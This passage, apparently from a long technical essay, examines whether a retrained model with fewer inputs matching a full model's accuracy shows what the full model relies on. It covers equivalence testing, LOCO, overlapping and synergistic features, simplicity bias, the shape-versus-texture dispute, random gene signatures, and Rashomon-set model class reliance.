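A paired test uses this information. The simplest one sets aside the cases that both models got right or both got wrong, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In the handwriting study, the reduced neural network classified about six more people correctly than the full one. If the models disagreed on six people and the reduced one was right about all of them, the two-sided p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither model were better) would be 0.03. If they disagreed on ten and the reduced one was right about eight, the accuracies would be the same but the p-value would be 0.11. Readers can't run this test when a paper reports only the two accuracies. A table of four counts (both right, only the full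 model right, only the reduced model right, both wrong) would let them run it and see how often the models disagree.

A finding of no significant difference doesn't establish that two models are equally accurate, because the test set may be too small to detect a real gap. Suppose the reduced model is really 5 percentage points less accurate, the models disagree on 30% of cases, and the test set has 100 cases. The standard error of the difference is then about 5.5 points, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect the gap only about 15% of the time. Smaller test sets make "no significant difference" more likely, so accepting it as evidence of parity gives studies that hope to show parity an incentive to use less test data.

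An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of parity. The researcher chooses a margin before seeing the results, say 1 point, and claims parity only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the 5% level, the entire 90% interval for the difference has to lie within the margin. If the only concern is that the reduced model might be worse, only one end of the interval has to. Even if the observed accuracies are identical, a 1-point margin requires about 2,700 test cases when the models disagree on 10% of them, and about 8,100 when they disagree on 30%.

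Some tests with a margin cannot show that a contribution is small. Williamson and colleagues propose one for cases where a small contribution would be scientifically uninteresting. Its null hypothesis is that the contribution of some inputs is no larger than a threshold β, so a significant result shows that it is larger. An insignificant result may just mean that there were too few cases. Arguing that the contribution is small requires the upper end of the confidence interval.

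Parity is also harder to test when the question is about the best possible predictors rather than two particular trained models. If the extra inputs add nothing, the best full and reduced predictors have the same loss on every case. The differences in loss then have no spread, so the usual formula for the margin of error fails when parity is true. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that standard t-tests are invalid here. Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating the two predictors on separate parts of the data, but according to *Semi-knockoffs* this makes real contributions substantially harder to detect. Yu and colleagues compromise by letting the two evaluations share some cases, 80% of each set in their simulations.

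Yu and colleagues then increase the number of combined inputs one at a time and stop when the test no longer finds a significant gap. This limits the risk of keeping too many to a level chosen in advance, but not the risk of keeping too few, which depends on the size of the gap and the amount of data. The risk of keeping too few matters more for a claim that a few inputs are enough.

Researchers can also make a reduced model appear to match the full one by trying many subsets of inputs and reporting the best result. There are 120 ways to choose three inputs out of ten. If all 120 reduced models had a true accuracy of 65% and their errors on 1,000 test cases were unrelated, the best of them would score about 69% on average. In practice, the models share inputs and make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller. But it benefits only the reduced model, since there is just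 one full model. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the subset using one part of the data and testing it once on cases not used to choose it.

### Where the experiment is the right one

Retraining is still the right way to find out whether some inputs are worth collecting, as the telescope and kidney-stone studies illustrate. The margin should then depend on the practical consequences of leaving those inputs out. For the test patients in the kidney-stone study, using three inputs instead of ten would mean about 10,700 fewer entries, which a hospital can weigh against the additional false alarms.

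Equal accuracy also weakens the case for a complicated model, as it did for COMPAS. An organisation that switches to the reduced model knows for certain that its model has only those few inputs. That is a good reason to prefer the reduced model, but it does not help explain the decisions the full model has already made.

The third use is to estimate how much an input contributes to prediction in a population. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, distinguish this population importance from algorithmic importance, which concerns a given fitted model, and from causal importance, which concerns what would happen if the input itself changed. These correspond roughly to claims (b), (c) and (d). Retraining is suited to estimating population importance. For example, Williamson and colleagues studied which features of HIV's proteins help predict whether the virus resists an antibody,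 using classifiers only as a means to learn about the virus.

The standard method is leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the retraining ablation that removes a single input. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, introduced it for predicting numbers. They train the models with and without input j on half of the data and compare their errors on each case in the other half:

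Δⱼ = |Y − prediction without j| − |Y − prediction with all inputs|

They estimate the mean or median of Δⱼ over new cases while holding the two fitted models fixed, so the result describes those two particular models. To account for testing many inputs, they divide the significance level by the number tested.

In one simulation, only 5 of 500 inputs affected the outcome. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, kept those five and twelve irrelevant inputs. LOCO worked as intended. Removing any of the five clearly increased the error, while the intervals for the other twelve lay around zero. But the fitted model gave those twelve non-zero weights, so its predictions did depend on them. It would therefore have been wrong to read their low LOCO scores as a description of what the model used, even though the scores were correct about the population.

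Removing one input can also change how the new model uses the rest. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that a method that selects its own inputs may choose quite different ones when input j is unavailable. The LOCO score then compares two models that differ in much more than their use of j.

Williamson and colleagues define a target that doesn't depend on any particular model. For a group of inputs s, it is

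ψₛ = V(best predictor with all inputs) − V(best predictor without s)

where V is a measure of performance in the population, such as accuracy or AUROC. Researchers estimate it by training flexible models with and without s. The answer depends on V: for the further input in the hospital example, ψ is 0 if V is accuracy and 0.18 if V is AUROC. Their reason for leaving particular models out of the definition is that an input with great predictive value can look unimportant merely because a given algorithm hardly uses it. The converse also holds, so a large ψ does not show that an existing model uses the input.

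Because s can contain several inputs, this target fits the experiment with a few inputs better than removing inputs one at a time does. In the coin example, removing either copy of the reading alone leaves the best possible accuracy at 80%, but removing both lowers it to 50%.

Verdinelli and Wasserman use squared error. If μ is the best prediction from all inputs and μ₋ⱼ the best prediction without input j, the LOCO target is

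ψⱼ = E[(μ − μ₋ⱼ)²]

where E denotes the average over the population. This equals the increase in squared error when j is missing. It is zero if another input duplicates j exactly, even if the outcome depends strongly on j. They consider that correct as a statement about prediction but expect users to misread it as "the outcome does not depend on j".

Their recommended version divides ψⱼ by the part of Xⱼ's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. Suppose the best prediction contains the term 2 × Xⱼ, Xⱼ has a variance of 1, and the other inputs predict 99% of that variance. The ordinary score is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which looks negligible, while the adjusted score is 4, the square of the weight. If another input is an exact copy of Xⱼ, the adjusted score becomes zero divided by zero, because the two inputs never differ in the data.

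## When inputs overlap, which one does a classifier use?

When two inputs are identical, the data cannot show which one matters. A trained classifier's weights determine how much it uses each one, but those weights depend on the training procedure as well as the data. A model retrained on fewer inputs can have very different weights from the original. For linear models, the change in weights can be derived with simple algebra.

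### How one weight absorbs another

Suppose a linear model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. It adds €3,000 for each square metre and subtracts €10,000 for each room, because more rooms in the same area means smaller rooms. If houses with one more room have 20 more square metres on average, refitting the model without floor area changes the weight for each room to −10,000 + 20 × 3,000 = +€50,000. The weight changes sign because the number of rooms now also acts as a proxy for area. Someone who took the reduced model as a description of the full one would wrongly conclude that extra rooms raise the full model's estimates.

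The general rule follows by substitution. Let the full model, fitted by least squares (which minimises the average squared error), be

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + e

where the error e is uncorrelated with both inputs. Because the inputs overlap, X₁ partly predicts X₂:

X₂ = c + dX₁ + u

Here d is the slope of X₂ on X₁, and u is the part of X₂ that X₁ cannot predict. Substituting this into the full model gives

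Y = (b₀ + b₂c) + (b₁ + b₂d)X₁ + (b₂u + e)

Neither u nor e is correlated with X₁, so this is the least-squares fit on X₁ alone. Its weight on X₁ is b₁ + b₂d, the old weight plus X₂'s weight times the slope. The reduced model omits only b₂u, which raises its average squared error by b₂² × Var(u). The same rule holds exactly for a linear classifier fitted by least squares to labels coded as −1 and 1, but only roughly for logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability.

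If two inputs each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.95, and b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, the full model gives X₁ no weight. The reduced model gives it a weight of 0.95, and its average squared error is higher by only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that scrambling an input of a least-squares model raises its average squared error by twice the input's squared weight times its variance, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Scrambling X₂ in the full model therefore raises the error by 2, about 20 times as much as retraining without X₂ does, and scrambling X₁ doesn't change it.

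Many training procedures penalise large weights, which affects how weight is divided among overlapping inputs. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. With two exact copies, only the total of their weights affects the predictions, so ridge splits the weight evenly because that makes the sum of squares smallest. For a total weight of 1, an even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting all the weight on one copy gives 1² + 0² = 1. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both of these splits, so with exact copies the outcome depends on details of the software. With near-copies, the lasso tends to keep the slightly better predictor and set the other's weight to zero.

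In the example with a correlation of 0.95, adding 0.2 times the penalty to the average squared error gives these weights:

| Training procedure | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.90 |

The ridge model relies on X₁ considerably, although X₁ adds no information to X₂. Nothing about the data differs between the rows.

### A correlation of 0.95 and a noisy label

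The same overlap can make a classifier that uses the wrong input almost as accurate as the best one. Let X₁ and X₂ be normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.95. The label is "yes" when X₂ is positive and "no" when it is negative, except that a random 35% of labels are flipped. The best model with access to both inputs predicts from the sign of X₂ and is right 65% of the time. Using X₁ as well doesn't improve accuracy, because X₁ carries no information about which labels are flipped.

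Now train a model on X₁ alone. Its best strategy is to predict from the sign of X₁. For two such inputs with correlation ρ, the signs differ in a share arccos(ρ)/π of cases, which is 10.1% here. The reduced model is right 65% of the time when the signs agree and 35% of the time when they differ:

0.899 × 65% + 0.101 × 35% = 62.0%

The gap is only 3 points, even though the full model never used X₁. If the best model is right in a share q of cases, the gap is (2q − 1) times the share of cases in which the signs differ. Noise in the labels therefore shrinks it:

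| Labels that match the sign of X₂ | Best full model | Model with X₁ only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 89.9% | 10.1 points |
| 80% | 80% | 73.9% | 6.1 points |
| 65% | 65% | 62.0% | 3.0 points |
| 55% | 55% | 54.0% | 1.0 point |

Without noise, few researchers would overlook the difference in accuracy. When noise lowers accuracy to 65%, about the accuracy of COMPAS, a researcher who allowed a 5-point margin would count the models as equally accurate, and one who used a significance test on 200 test cases would miss the difference about three times in four. Noise narrows the accuracy gap but doesn't make the models more alike, since their predictions differ on 10.1% of cases in every row.

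A full model trained with a strong ridge penalty might give the two inputs roughly equal weight. It would be right 63.5% of the time, between the other two. Scrambling one input at a time in each trained classifier separates all three:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | X₁ scrambled | X₂ scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only X₂ | 65.0% | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Weights both equally | 63.5% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
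| Uses only X₁ | 62.0% | 50.0% | 62.0% |

With a small enough training set, chance could decide which input a classifier uses. In 100 training cases, the two signs differ in about ten. If they differ in exactly ten, there is a 9% chance that X₁ matches the label in more of those cases than X₂ does, and a 15% chance that the two tie. So a procedure that keeps whichever input fits the training cases better would sometimes keep X₁.

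### Strong and weak relevance

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, introduced terms for these differences, and Kohavi and John (1997) developed them in *Wrappers for Feature Subset Selection*. Their definitions concern the probability of the label. Let R be all the inputs other than Xᵢ:

- Xᵢ is strongly relevant if P(Y | Xᵢ, R) differs from P(Y | R) for some values, so it carries information that all the others together lack.
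- Xᵢ is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but P(Y | Xᵢ, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some smaller set S of the other inputs. It is informative only when certain other inputs are missing.
- Xᵢ is irrelevant if it is neither, so it adds nothing to any set of other inputs.

Each class implies something different about removal, at least for the best possible predictor:

| Class | Remove this input alone | Remove its substitutes too | Example |
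|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly relevant | Prediction gets worse | Prediction gets worse | X₂ in the noisy-label example |
| Weakly relevant | No change | Prediction gets worse | X₁ in that example; either copy of the coin reading |
| Irrelevant | No change | Its own absence still makes no difference | A random number |

"Worse" here refers to the probabilities; accuracy may stay the same, as in the hospital example.

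A reduced model's success provides little evidence about these classes. For example, the 62% classifier's only input is weakly relevant, and the best full model doesn't need it.

The relevance classes also don't show which inputs a trained model uses, because they describe only the data. For example, the ridge model gave weight to a weakly relevant input that the least-squares model ignored. Models can even use irrelevant inputs, as the lasso did in Lei and colleagues' simulation.

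### Inputs that work only together

In the examples so far, one input could replace another. In the opposite case, called synergy, inputs are informative only in combination. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which X₁ and X₂ are fair coin tosses and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is heads. A classifier that sees only X₁ or only X₂ has a 50% chance of guessing the label, but one that sees both can be right every time.

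Both inputs are strongly relevant, but a researcher who tested each one alone would discard both. Removing either from the full set lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the two losses add up to 100 points. But the full model was only 50 points better than guessing, so the losses can't be shares of its performance. With two exact copies, by contrast, removing either one doesn't change accuracy, and the losses add up to zero.

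Synergy also makes it risky to infer from a retrained model's failure that its inputs are uninformative. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied a generalisation of exclusive-or called parity. Each case is a string of bits. Half of the bits are relevant, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd. A model that lacks even one relevant bit can only guess. Paren trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on 80,000 strings of 18 bits. After 10,000 training steps, it was right on 50.1% of new strings. With 100,000 steps and the same amount of data, it was right on 100%. A researcher who had stopped at 10,000 steps would have seen no sign that the inputs fully determined the label.

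### Which cue does a neural network pick up?

There is no formula for how weight moves between overlapping inputs in a neural network, so researchers build datasets in which two cues both predict the label during training, then separate the cues at test time. A cue is a property such as colour or shape. It usually involves many pixels, so it corresponds to a group of inputs.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of shapes that varied in outline, colour and surface texture. In some training sets, two of these cues each determined the label completely. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, froze them, and then trained a linear classifier to recover each cue from the networks' internal activity. When colour and shape were equally predictive, colour was much easier to recover, and in some layers shape was harder to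 recover than it had been before training. When the two cues were shape and texture, shape was easier to recover. In untrained networks, colour was already the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture, so the outcome seems to depend partly on which cue is easiest to extract at the start.

A network's output may not depend on a cue even if the cue can be recovered from the network. Hermann and Lampinen tested this dependence more directly with strings of 32 bits. Sixteen bits carried an easy cue, which a linear model could extract, and the other sixteen carried a difficult cue based on exclusive-or. They kept the difficult cue matching the label in 90% of cases and varied how often the easy cue matched it. They trained a five-layer network on 256 strings, then tested it on data in which only one of the cues was still predictive. When the easy cue matched the label in 80% of training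 cases, the network already relied on it more than on the difficult cue, even though the difficult cue was more predictive.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found more extreme cases. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce simple functions. The researchers made images by joining a small picture of a handwritten zero with one of a car, or a handwritten one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. They trained four kinds of image network on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified them perfectly. Replacing the vehicle with one from a random other image had no effect on the trained networks, but replacing the digit in the same way reduced them to guessing.

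The vehicles were still informative. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% when Shah and colleagues trained it to distinguish cars from trucks using only the vehicle half of each image. With a 5-point margin, this would be a successful reduced model, because half the image gives nearly the accuracy of the whole. A researcher who inferred claim (c) from claim (a) would conclude that the full network recognises vehicles, even though changing the vehicle made no difference to its output.

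In another of their datasets, the simple cue was also the less reliable one. Each case was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number classified 95% of cases correctly. Each of the other numbers determined the label perfectly, but only through a pattern of seven alternating bands. Networks trained on all 50 numbers relied only on the first and reached about 95%. Trained without the first number, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. They therefore had enough data to learn the better cues, but the simple one prevented them from doing so. Scarce training data, an earlier explanation for why removing inputs can raise accuracy, does not explain this result.

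Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers showed the extreme form of the bias on partly synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature. Ordinary photographs don't come in two separate halves. The result may not hold for every network even on this task, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the vehicles. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the inference that a full model relies on the same inputs as a reduced model that matches its accuracy.

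### Predictive value and availability

"Simple" is hard to define in a way that covers both bands of numbers and pictures of trucks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is the share of cases in which its sign matches the label, which was 65% for X₂ in the noisy-label example. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

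They generated data with two hidden cues and spread each over 100 inputs. To make one cue more available, they multiplied its contribution to those inputs by a constant. This doesn't change how well the cue predicts the label, so the best possible classifier would be unaffected. They then tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues, including ones in which the cues disagreed. Comparing the network's decisions with those of the best possible classifier showed whether the network relied on the amplified cue more than the data justified.

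Networks favoured the more available cue when both cues had a predictivity of 90%. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when its predictivity was only 85%. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer created it, and deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues also proved that an idealised, very wide network with one nonlinear layer is always more sensitive to the more available of two equally predictive cues. The proof uses several approximations, so it supports the experiments but doesn't cover the networks used in practice.

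Size has a similar effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 network relied too much on whichever was larger. In photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background (water or land) also predicts the type of bird, the network likewise relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying water birds on land and land birds on water.

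A cue's availability and its predictiveness can be hard to separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. A cue that scores high on such a measure could therefore be easy to extract, highly predictive, or both.

### The amount of data and the kind of network

If easy cues attract networks early, more training data might lead them to a better but more difficult one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a prediction with numbers. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the model itself, which takes L bits, and whatever the model fails to predict, which takes D bits per case. For N cases, the total is

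L + N × D

A more predictive cue has a smaller D than a simple cue but a larger L, so it is the better choice only when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. For example, if the more predictive cue takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per case, it is the better choice above 20,000 cases.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer. In other versions, the extra cue was a small watermark, which was highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. The researchers varied the dataset size and shuffled one cue at a time to find which one each network depended on most. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks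 changed gradually and used both cues for a while.

With more training data, the networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in one version, and from shape to the watermark in the other. Two networks with the same design and inputs can therefore rely on different cues because one had more training cases. This can affect the experiment even when the researcher controls everything. If a hospital retrains its full model on next year's larger dataset, the new model could use different inputs, and its overall accuracy might barely show the change.

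The kind of network matters too. Paren compared transformers with plain multilayer networks on parity cues of varying length and reliability. The transformers did better with noisy cues and the plain networks with long ones, especially when the plain networks had more data. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

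In one of Paren's tests, five short cues each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, longer cue always matched it. With 8,000 training cases, both kinds of network fitted almost every training case but had trouble learning the perfect cue once it was 10 bits long (14 bits if the weak cues were very short).

### Shape or texture?

An object's shape and surface texture usually point to the same answer in photographs, and the best-known dispute about overlapping cues is over which of the two classifiers use. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, favour texture. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly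 named the texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that the conflict was unfair. The software spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which made texture the stronger signal, and the textures still contained colours and bits of outline. The paper also argues that a network may follow a cue in a conflict because that cue is conspicuous, even if the network needs another cue more for ordinary photographs.

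Their alternative is to suppress one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much of its accuracy a trained network keeps. To suppress texture, they smoothed away fine detail while preserving edges. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A coarse 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object. The results, as shares of each viewer's original accuracy, were:

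| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The last two rows have the same architecture, so the difference between them shows that training also matters a great deal. The type of image matters too. When the team trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image, suppressing colour was especially damaging for medical images, and suppressing texture for aerial and satellite images.

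However, smoothing and shuffling may not do equal damage. If shuffling destroys more of the information that anyone would need to recognise the object, accuracy will fall further even if the network doesn't depend on shape more than on texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this by measuring how much harder each transformation makes it to tell categories apart, using a fixed set of image measurements that doesn't involve the networks under test. When both transformations did equal damage by this measure, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

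This reversal is less decisive than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the transformations. They replaced tile-shuffling with smooth warping, and edge-preserving smoothing with an ordinary blur, which damages outlines more. At one representative setting, before any matching, the five networks kept an average of 68% of their accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. So the new transformations may account for much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues. The matching also depends on the chosen image measurements, which may be more sensitive to one kind of damage than the other.

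Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often could not agree on which texture a conflict image contained. They also criticise the usual score, the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers combined, because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On their own test images, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But their images present one cue at a time, so they measure how well a network can recognise each cue without the other, which is closer to sufficiency than to reliance. A network that can recognise a cat from its outline may still rely on the fur when both are visible.

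Suppressing a cue can also fail to reveal that a network uses it, because a second, redundant cue may still support the right answer and preserve most of the network's accuracy. ResNet-50 could therefore make considerable use of texture and still keep 80% of its accuracy after smoothing. The evidence supports claims about particular trained networks, but not a general claim that CNNs rely on shape or on texture. It shows, for example, that a ResNet-50 with basic training loses about a fifth of its accuracy when a filter smooths away fine detail, and almost three quarters when the image is cut into 36 tiles and shuffled.

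## How much can equally accurate classifiers differ in what they use?

In data with thousands of overlapping inputs, a great many small sets of inputs can match a classifier's accuracy, so a match by one set doesn't show that the classifier uses those inputs.

### Random genes

The best-known examples come from gene expression data, which record how active each of thousands of genes is in a tissue sample. In the early 2000s, research teams published short lists of genes that predicted whether a breast cancer would spread, but the lists had hardly any genes in common. In 2005 Liat Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed the data behind a well-known list of 70 genes and found that the same data could have produced many other lists that predicted equally well. The genes selected depended heavily on which patients were in the training set.

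In 2011 David Venet and colleagues compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of genes of the same size. About 60% of the signatures did not predict patients' outcomes significantly better than the random sets did. Their explanation was that much of the gene activity in a breast tumour varies with how fast its cells multiply, so almost any large set of genes measures the tumour's growth.

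Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, ran a similar comparison on 30 datasets, 25 of them gene expression data. They trained random forests on random subsets of the inputs, using 83 subset sizes from 1 to 2,000, and averaged the results over 20 draws for each size. In one test, they trained on 90 lung tissue samples and tested on 114 samples from another dataset. Training on 200 randomly chosen genes gave about the same AUROC as training on all 54,675.

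Two random sets of 200 genes from a pool this large share fewer than one gene on average, and about half of all such pairs share none. If matching the full model's accuracy showed that the full model relies only on the matching inputs, then two matching sets with no genes in common would imply a contradiction, that the full model relies only on the first set and also only on the second.

Random subsets counted as matching or beating the full set on 28 of the 30 datasets, but the criterion was loose. Their AUROC was higher on 4 datasets, equal on 11, and only within 2% or 5% of the full set's on the other 13. In the lung test above, no random subset reached the full set's accuracy, even though the AUROC matched. Some test sets were also tiny. The colon cancer dataset has 62 samples, which left about a dozen for testing. One of the two failures in the results table is Madelon, though the accompanying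 text names a drug-activity dataset instead. Madelon is an artificial dataset in which the label depends on a few inputs acting together, hidden among hundreds of useless ones. Random subsets should fail on it because they rarely contain enough of those few inputs.

Neekhra and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that any arbitrary set of inputs is as good as any other. In five of their six comparisons with published gene lists, a random set of the same size was 7 to 13 points less accurate. For one leukaemia dataset, 51 published genes gave 98.6% accuracy, compared with 86% for 51 random genes. Combining nine models trained on different random subsets raised the random-gene accuracy to 93%, but the combined model can use several hundred genes. Their results are good evidence that many different sets suffice once the sets are large enough, and this weaker claim is enough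 to argue against a unique decisive set.

### Dispensable together, but not one by one

Gene expression datasets usually have far more inputs than cases, but Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) had 44,780 cases and only 245 inputs in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*. They had teams of language models solve problems and trained classifiers to predict whether the team's answer would be correct. Most of the inputs measured how uncertain the models were about each next word.

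Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest on all 245 inputs, and it was 85.85% accurate. When they repeatedly dropped the least useful inputs and retrained, accuracy peaked at 86.77% with 25 inputs, so the other 220 could be removed together without lowering accuracy. Yet removing one input from the full set, the length of the text that a single model had written for the same problem, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Both results can hold if that input was among the 25. That drop may also be partly noise, since the paper reports only that the standard deviation of accuracy between rounds of testing was less than 2 points.

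They also ranked the inputs by five other methods, including one that scores how much a trained random forest gains from each input. In four of the five, the top input was whether the single model had solved the problem on its own. But removing that input and retraining reduced performance less than removing the text length did. This is probably because a retrained forest can rely instead on another highly ranked input, the single model's accuracy, much as the retrained star classifier could use colours in place of redshift.

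### Two kinds of reliance

The algorithm reliance and model reliance of Fisher and colleagues are both ratios of losses. Let f be the model that a training procedure produces from all the inputs, and f₋₁ the model it produces without input X₁. Algorithm reliance compares their losses:

algorithm reliance on X₁ = loss of f₋₁ / loss of f

Model reliance involves only f. Let e_orig be its ordinary average loss, and e_switch its average loss when each case has another case's X₁ value. Then

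model reliance on X₁ = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling X₁ does not change the loss, and 2 means that the loss doubles. Values below 1 are possible, for instance when a model has learned a relationship backwards. To reduce the influence of chance, Fisher and colleagues average over every possible pairing of cases instead of shuffling the column once. With 1,000 cases there are 999,000 pairings, so for large datasets they offer a version that needs less computation because it only swaps values between two halves of the data. X₁ can also be a group of inputs that are scrambled together.

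In the example with two copies of a coin reading, using the error rate as the loss, algorithm reliance on X₁ is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1 for both classifiers. Because f1 always outputs X₁, scrambling X₁ raises its error to 50%, so its model reliance on X₁ is 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5. The other classifier, f2, always outputs X₂, so its model reliance on X₁ is 1.

### The set of all good models

Since equally good models can rely on an input to different degrees, Fisher and colleagues study all the good models at once. They start with a class F of models, such as all linear models, a reference model f_ref, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is at most ε above the reference model's:

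R(ε) = { f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε }

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in 2001 for cases where different models fit the same data equally well.

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance within this set. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model in the class depends much on the input, and if the lower end is well above 1, every good model depends on it. The range is the same whichever training algorithm someone uses to pick a model from the class. In the coin example, model class reliance on X₁ runs from 1 to 2.5, even with a tolerance of zero.

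A reduced model has a reliance of 1 on every input it lacks. If the reduced model is in the class and its loss is within ε of the full model's, it belongs to the full model's Rashomon set. Accuracy parity therefore shows that at least one good model does without the discarded inputs, but it puts no upper limit on how much other good models, including the full model, rely on them.

If the lower end of the range is above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input, including models that nobody has examined. The full model therefore relies on it too, as long as it belongs to the class and performs well enough.

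### How the tolerance changes the range

The range can widen quickly as the tolerance grows. In the earlier linear example with a correlation of 0.95, the best model gives X₂ a weight of 1 and ignores X₁. If the part of the outcome that neither input predicts has a variance of 1, that model's average squared error is also 1. A model that does the reverse, with a weight of 1 on X₁ and none on X₂, has an error of 1.1. Scrambling X₁ raises this to 3, so its reliance on X₁ is 3 / 1.1 = 2.73. For the class of all linear models, the highest possible reliance on X₁ is:

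| Tolerance, as a share of the best model's error | Highest reliance on X₁ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.19 |
| 5% | 1.90 |
| 10% | 2.73 |

A tolerance of 10% includes models that depend heavily on X₁. A researcher who treats two accuracies as equal within a wide margin allows a similarly wide range of models.

Nobody can calculate the range by checking every model, since a class usually contains infinitely many. Fisher and colleagues turn the search into a series of fitting problems. To find a lower limit, they choose a number γ of zero or more and look for the model in the class with the smallest value of γ × e_orig + e_switch. Call that smallest value h. Every model in the class then satisfies

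e_switch ≥ h − γ × e_orig

Dividing by e_orig gives a lower limit on model reliance of h / e_orig − γ. For models whose loss is at most T, the highest loss that the Rashomon set allows, the limit is at least h / T − γ. For example, if h is 4, γ is 2 and T is 1, every model in the set has a reliance of at least 2. Repeating this for different values of γ gives the tightest limit. Each step amounts to training a model on a mixture of real and scrambled cases, with weights that depend on γ. A similar search gives the upper limit, although the fitting problems are harder. The procedure is practical for linear models and some more flexible ones, but not for neural networks.

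### A cloud inside a ring

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the definitions with simulated points in a plane. One class forms a round cloud centred on zero. Each point in the other class starts in the same cloud and moves one unit in a random direction, which spreads the class into a ring. The classifiers are curves of limited complexity, trained on 300 points and tested on another 300.

A good classifier needs both coordinates to draw a closed curve between the cloud and the ring. The reference classifier's reliance on the horizontal coordinate X₁ was 3.47, meaning that scrambling X₁ more than tripled its loss. A classifier retrained on one coordinate can only divide the plane with straight parallel lines, which cut through the ring. Algorithm reliance compares the reference classifier with one of these poor one-coordinate classifiers, which has little in common with any good solution. Model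 class reliance considers only classifiers whose loss is at most about 10% above the reference classifier's. In this set, the classifiers that relied on X₁ most and least both drew ovals around the cloud, but with different shapes.

### What COMPAS might be using

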